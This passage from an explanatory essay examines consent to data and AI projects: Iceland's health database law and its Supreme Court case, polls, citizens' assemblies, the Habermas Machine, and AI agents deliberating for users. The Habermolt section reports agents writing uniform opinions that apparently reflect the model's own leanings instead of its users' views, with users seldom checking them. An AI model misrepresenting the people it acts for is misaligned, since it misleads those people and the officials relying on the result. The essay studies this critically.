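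The anthropologists Gísli Pálsson and Paul Rabinow nevertheless called the law "clearly the product of informed democratic consent". They cited the favourable polls, a vote of 37 to 20 in parliament and nine months of intense public debate, which is more than most laws get. Árnason and Árnason reply that the government had settled the outcome in advance. Opposition members had proposed a rival bill, under which a company would build a temporary database for each approved study and destroy it afterwards, but the minister refused to let parliament debate the two bills together.

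The American health lawyer George Annas argued that a community can approve a research project but can't require its members to take part. On this view, Iceland's parliament could legitimately decide to create a database, but even after a flawless debate, its decision would not count as each patient's consent to be included.

### The daughter who objected

Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir, a teenager whose father had died in 1991, brought the case that did the most damage to the law. In 2000 her guardian asked the medical director of health to keep her father's records out of the database. The director refused because the law gave relatives of the dead no such right, and Ragnhildur sued.

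In *Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland* (2003), the Icelandic Supreme Court held that Ragnhildur could not exercise her father's right to opt out, because it had ended with his death. But she had an interest of her own, because transferring his records could intrude on her privacy by revealing hereditary traits that she might share.

The state answered that nobody could identify anyone in the database. The court accepted that identity numbers could be encrypted securely, but the plan seemed to involve little else beyond leaving out names and exact addresses. A person's age, municipality, marital status, education, occupation and illness might still identify her. A fishing village of 300 people may have only one divorced 52-year-old vet with epilepsy. The law did not limit which of these details the company could receive, and it left most of the protection to officials and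 committees. The judges ruled that supervision could not replace clear rules in the law, and upheld the daughter's right to refuse. They did not say that presumed consent always violates the constitution.

Nobody ever built the database. When the Icelandic Supreme Court ruled, almost five years after parliament passed the law, work on the database had not begun, and the court noted doubts that it ever would. There were probably several reasons. Many doctors disliked the deal, and the judgment meant that parliament would probably have to amend the law. deCODE's share price had fallen from 56 dollars to 2 before recovering slightly. The company may also no longer have needed the database. According to a description that openDemocracy quotes, it had already combined genetic, medical and family data on Icelanders by other means.

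One of those means was to ask people. The migraine study *Rare variants with large effects provide functional insights* reports that about 155,000 Icelanders, close to half the population, have signed consent forms and given deCODE blood or cheek-swab samples. That is strong evidence against the claim that such research is possible only if the state presumes consent. But asking took much longer, and it still affected people who had not agreed. *Imputing Parental Genotypes Through Mendelian Imputation* describes how deCODE used volunteers' DNA and family trees to estimate the genes of close relatives who had never agreed to take part, so a relative's refusal protects her less as more people volunteer. Iceland's data protection authority refused to let deCODE link these estimates to hospital records without the relatives' informed consent, but it allowed a version in which the company calculated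 the estimates for an analysis without storing them.

### Why a poll answer is not consent

A poll is a better way of finding opposition than counting opt-outs, because pollsters contact people who would never send in a form. In Iceland, a Gallup poll taken when the law passed found 58 percent in favour, but only 13 percent said they had a good grasp of the issue. Even if everyone in that 13 percent was in favour, at least 45 of every 58 supporters did not claim to have a good grasp of it.

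The same would be true of a poll about AI in public services. Residents of the country in the first invented offer might be asked, "Do you support using AI to prevent 400 early deaths a year?" Most would surely say yes. If they were asked instead, "Should patients lose the right to have an official reconsider a refusal of treatment?", most would probably say no. Both questions describe the same offer, but a fair one would have to include the benefit, all three conditions and the alternatives, and many respondents would hang up before hearing it all.

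People also change opinions they formed in a few seconds. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) cites work by the political scientist James Fishkin, who gathers representative samples of citizens to discuss an issue before polling them. About 70 percent of participants change their views when they believe their voice matters. A government that acts on people's first answers may therefore be acting on views that most of them would revise.

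An ordinary sample includes few members of small groups. If a pollster questions 1,000 residents of that country at random, about 50 will be northerners, the people whose language and customs are most at risk. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the whole country but 14 for the north. If 50 percent of the northerners in the sample were in favour, the true figure for the north could be from 36 to 64 percent. To measure opinion in the north as precisely as in the whole country, the pollster would have to question about 1,000 northerners separately.

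Even a bigger sample would not turn answers into consent, because nobody has asked respondents to agree to anything. A woman who tells a pollster that she favours AI in hospitals has not waived her own right of appeal, let alone her neighbour's. If she says she is against it, she gets no exemption and the government can go ahead. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) uses the "ladder" of participation devised by the American planner Sherry Arnstein in 1969, which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top and counts consultation without power as tokenism. The paper also warns against "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to take part but gives them no real say. Polls become participation-washing when a minister presents them as permission. They are more useful for testing somebody else's claim that the public agrees.

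### Panels that consent for everyone

People could give better answers if they had more time, but a whole population can't spend three weeks studying data policy. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose that a small number of people study it for the rest. They start from the consent notices on websites, which hardly anyone reads, and argue that individual consent also fails when one person's data reveals something about another. They would replace or supplement individual consent with "consent assemblies", modelled on the citizens' assemblies that Ireland has used for questions such as abortion.

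In one case that Kyi and colleagues imagine, a start-up wants to train an image generator on photos that people have uploaded to other companies' websites. Many users ticked a box about sharing data with third parties long before such generators existed, so the national data protection authority convenes a citizens' assembly. Organisers of such assemblies typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random and draw 30 to 200 members by lot from those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in age, gender, income and so on. Kyi and colleagues would also balance attitudes to privacy, and in this case they include people who never uploaded anything, because they may appear in their friends' pictures.

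The start-up explains what it wants, and independent lawyers and engineers explain the risks. Members question them, discuss the request in small groups, and accept it, accept it with conditions or refuse it. The assembly forwards only recommendations that at least 75 percent of members support. In this story it refuses, because users could not have foreseen the new purpose when they ticked the box. If technology or the law changes, a new assembly with different members reconsiders the request.

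Such a panel would know far more than poll respondents, and its power to set conditions is valuable. An assembly on the invented health system, for example, could accept the AI on condition that patients can still appeal. But the proposal is still only a design, and Kyi and colleagues call for trials to find out how it would work. They acknowledge that individuals would lose some control over their own data, that assemblies take time and need new institutions, and that companies will try to influence them. An assembly may also struggle to give consent as specific as European data protection law requires. To address these drawbacks, they suggest neutral organisers, online meetings, separate assemblies for groups with particular concerns, and a right for individuals to opt out of the result.

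The 75 percent threshold protects minorities less than it seems to. An assembly of 100 that mirrored the invented country would have five northerners, and the other 95 could reach the threshold without them. Members of citizens' assemblies also tend to agree. Kyi and colleagues cite research in which 90 percent of proposed policies had the support of more than 70 percent of members, and three-quarters had the support of more than 90 percent. A separate northern assembly would help only if the national one could not overrule it.

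A refusal may not last, either, because the company can revise its proposal and ask for another assembly. If each new assembly has a one in five chance of accepting, a company that asks five times has about a two in three chance of getting at least one yes. The rules would need to set a minimum interval between requests, or require each new proposal to meet the objections to the last one.

How much a refusal matters also depends on who can set it aside. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks public processes by how much power an authority hands over. At the lowest level, the public has no role. At the next, it only gives advice. One level up, its decision takes effect unless the authority vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance, and above that the decision is binding. Kyi and colleagues would let regulators and companies depart from an assembly's recommendation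 if they explain why, so the assembly would have well short of binding power. AI companies have mostly treated public input as advice too. Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to write principles for an AI model and trained a research model on them, but used only one of the principles to train a model it released.

### How the Habermas Machine finds common ground

Thorough consultation can be very slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Over 20 years, patients, doctors and others affected helped to design a new algorithm that weighs ten factors. Both doctors and patient groups praised the result.

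Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to speed up one part of such a process, the search for a statement that people with different views can all support. In 2024 they tested a version of their system, the Habermas Machine. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people reach mutual understanding through communication.

1. Up to five participants each wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They did not talk to one another.
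2. A language model drafted a number of possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model, trained on rankings that earlier participants had made, predicted how each member of the group would rank the drafts.
4. The system combined the predicted rankings, as in an election, to select the most promising drafts.
5. The participants ranked the selected statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
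6. The system used the criticisms to produce revised statements in the same way. The participants ranked these too, and finally chose between the original winner and the revised one.

The election in step 4 favours compromises. Suppose two people want clinics to use English for everything, two want the national language for everything, and one wants English records but consultations in the national language. If the first four rank the mixed option second, it beats each of the other options by three votes to two, although it is only one person's favourite. But if four of the five want English for everything, English wins by four to one.

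The procedure took about 15 minutes per question. According to Zaghouani, more than 5,700 people took part in the tests, and just over 56 percent preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Tessler and colleagues report that the groups were less divided afterwards and that the revised statements won more approval than the first ones. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority more than its share. The main results held in a sample chosen to represent the UK population.

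These results are encouraging, but they come from small groups with nothing at stake. The preference for the machine was modest, and it was compared with people playing the role of mediator, who were not necessarily experienced. Its greater advantage is that it works in seconds and could, in principle, process thousands of opinions. Also, a participant who endorses a paragraph about the voting age has not thereby consented to a law. Tessler and colleagues say the system should supply proposals for people to discuss, change or reject, and should not make binding policy.

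They name other limits as well. People might lie about their opinions to shift the result once real decisions depended on it. The model that predicts rankings may misread people who write in non-standard English or another language, and these could be the people whose language is at risk. Participants who never meet may not develop the trust they need to carry out an agreement. In very large groups, the system might produce bland statements or attribute opinions to people who never expressed them. Nobody could easily check a summary of 1,000 contributions.

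One proposed remedy is to divide 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then combine the statements in two further rounds. People could inspect every stage. But if northerners made up 5 percent of the participants and organisers seated everyone at random, about 60 of the 100 tables would have no northerner, and most of the others would have only one. Northerners' concerns could easily drop out in the first round.

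### Whether agreement is the purpose

Some critics think the machine is built for the wrong goal. Zaghouani reports an argument by Volpe (2025) that Habermas did not want people to steer deliberation towards consensus. On this reading, people exercise their autonomy by deliberating with one another, and a system that searches for the most acceptable wording can satisfy everyone while bypassing that exercise. Other critics add that choosing what the system should maximise is already a political decision.

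This criticism applies especially to questions of sacrifice. A group might endorse the sentence "AI should improve health care while respecting our languages" even though its members disagree about what to do when the two conflict. A statement that hid this disagreement would be worse than none, because a minister could cite it as agreement. Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can take other forms, including a statement that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another. Participants may also accept a result as fair without liking it.

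Zaghouani proposes stronger protection by requiring every draft to include at least one minority criticism and a line naming any unresolved conflict of values. People could trace each clause to the contributions behind it and challenge it if it misrepresented them. They would also have to approve the final text, and could veto it. This is a plan for future experiments, but it would make the procedure more suitable for consent because people could see what they were being asked to give up.

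### Agents that deliberate for people

Reading drafts and writing criticisms still takes time, and many people would not bother. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents take part in discussions on their users' behalf. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It looks for new discussions at intervals she chooses and joins those it judges it has enough information about. In each one, it writes an opinion for her and ranks the statements that other agents have proposed. She can correct anything the agent has done, and the site then recalculates the result. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions.

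The agents tended to sound alike. Opinions they wrote on their own had an average similarity score of 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the user had first answered questions about the topic. Only 33 opinions followed such answers, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Longer notes about a user did not make her agent's opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own leanings came through in place of the user's.

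Users rarely checked their agents' opinions. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. Perhaps the other 83 were satisfied, but their silence is no better evidence than that of the Icelanders who never sent in a form. Corrections also had limited effect, because changing an agent's notes affected what it wrote later but didn't fix similar errors in earlier discussions.

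The resulting group statements were broad but vague. When two AI models compared ten ways of producing a statement, they judged that the website's own method best represented the agents' opinions. But they gave its statements only 1.5 and 2.2 out of 5 for how easily anyone could act on them. A single model instructed to be specific scored 2.9 and 3.9, but its statements represented the agents less well overall. People asked to consent to a sacrifice need a specific statement of it, including the conditions that some of them will hate.

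### Using AI to decide how much to entrust to AI

Letting an AI system help a society decide what to hand over to AI creates a conflict of interest, because the companies that build the best mediators also sell the systems under discussion. A model may also be biased even if nobody intended it. In the most extreme case on the Habermolt website, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own opened with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". If agents repeat one another on a question about controlling technology, even widespread agreement among them is weak evidence of what their users think.

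Refusing all such help would be too strict, though. Human experts and facilitators have interests too, and a society that needed 20 years to agree on each algorithm would in practice leave the decisions to whoever acted first. An AI can translate contributions made in a minority language, find arguments that a discussion has missed, or draft a summary for people to correct. People still make the decision as long as they can reject the draft and vote by a method that does not depend on the AI.

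Organisers could also test an AI mediator's influence by giving the same opinions to mediators from competing companies and to a human one, then comparing the results. If one system's statements consistently favoured giving more tasks to AI, participants would know to distrust it on that subject. AI representatives are harder to justify here because the question is how much people should delegate, and someone who lets an agent answer it for her has delegated that decision too.

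### Protecting those who bear most of the cost

| Procedure | Who takes part | What they know | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed consent | Everyone, mostly by silence | Often very little | Keeps out one person's data, if she acts in time |
| Opinion poll | A sample | What the question tells them | Nothing by itself |
| Consent assembly | 30 to 200 people chosen by lot | A good deal, after expert evidence | May block a proposal until the next request |
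| Habermas Machine | Anyone the organisers invite | What they bring, plus the group's drafts | Leads to a new draft |
| AI representatives | Users' agents, mostly without the users | Whatever the agent noted | Changes the result, if the user notices |

None of these procedures protects the northerners much by itself, because each counts them as 5 percent of the country although they make far more than 5 percent of the sacrifice. They would need additional safeguards, and the right ones depend on the procedure.

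Presumed consent needs an exit that is easy to use and still works years later. In the invented country, the government could let any northern family choose the old arrangements for a dying relative by telling a nurse, with no form or deadline. If the 400 lives saved each year were spread evenly across the population, about 20 would be northerners, so the rest of the country could keep the other 380 even if the whole north left the system. An individual exit is better still, because a northerner who wants the AI's care can keep it when her neighbours refuse. But exit works badly for shared goods. A patient can't keep a northern-speaking clinic open alone, and even if she declines to have her records copied, a relative's DNA may reveal her genes.

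A veto suits shared goods better. The government could let a northern assembly block the conditions that fall mainly on the north, such as the hospital schedule and the loss of the northern language in local clinics. It need not let the assembly block the whole AI system, since 100,000 people could then deny treatment to 1.9 million others. If the assembly used its veto, the company would have to offer the north different terms or leave it out. The assembly should also have to hear from northern patients whom the system might save, because they have as much claim to speak for the north as the defenders of its customs do.

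A poll can show who needs compensation, though it gives no one a way out or a veto. By polling a separate sample of northerners, the government could find out which losses they mind most and whether visiting nurses or paid leave would make up for any of them. It should pay before the change takes effect, given how long Dutch parents waited for compensation after the childcare benefits affair. If some people say no payment would be enough, the government has a reason to use a procedure that lets them refuse.

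Agreements that people reach with an AI's help should have an expiry date, because both the mediator and the system under discussion may be out of date within a few years. Ovadya and colleagues mention that a public decision could bind an authority for only two years. Northern clinics could try the AI on those terms and keep their interpreters in the meantime. After two years, the old arrangements should return unless the northerners voted to continue. People who did nothing would then get their clinics back, whereas Icelanders who did nothing lost control of their records.
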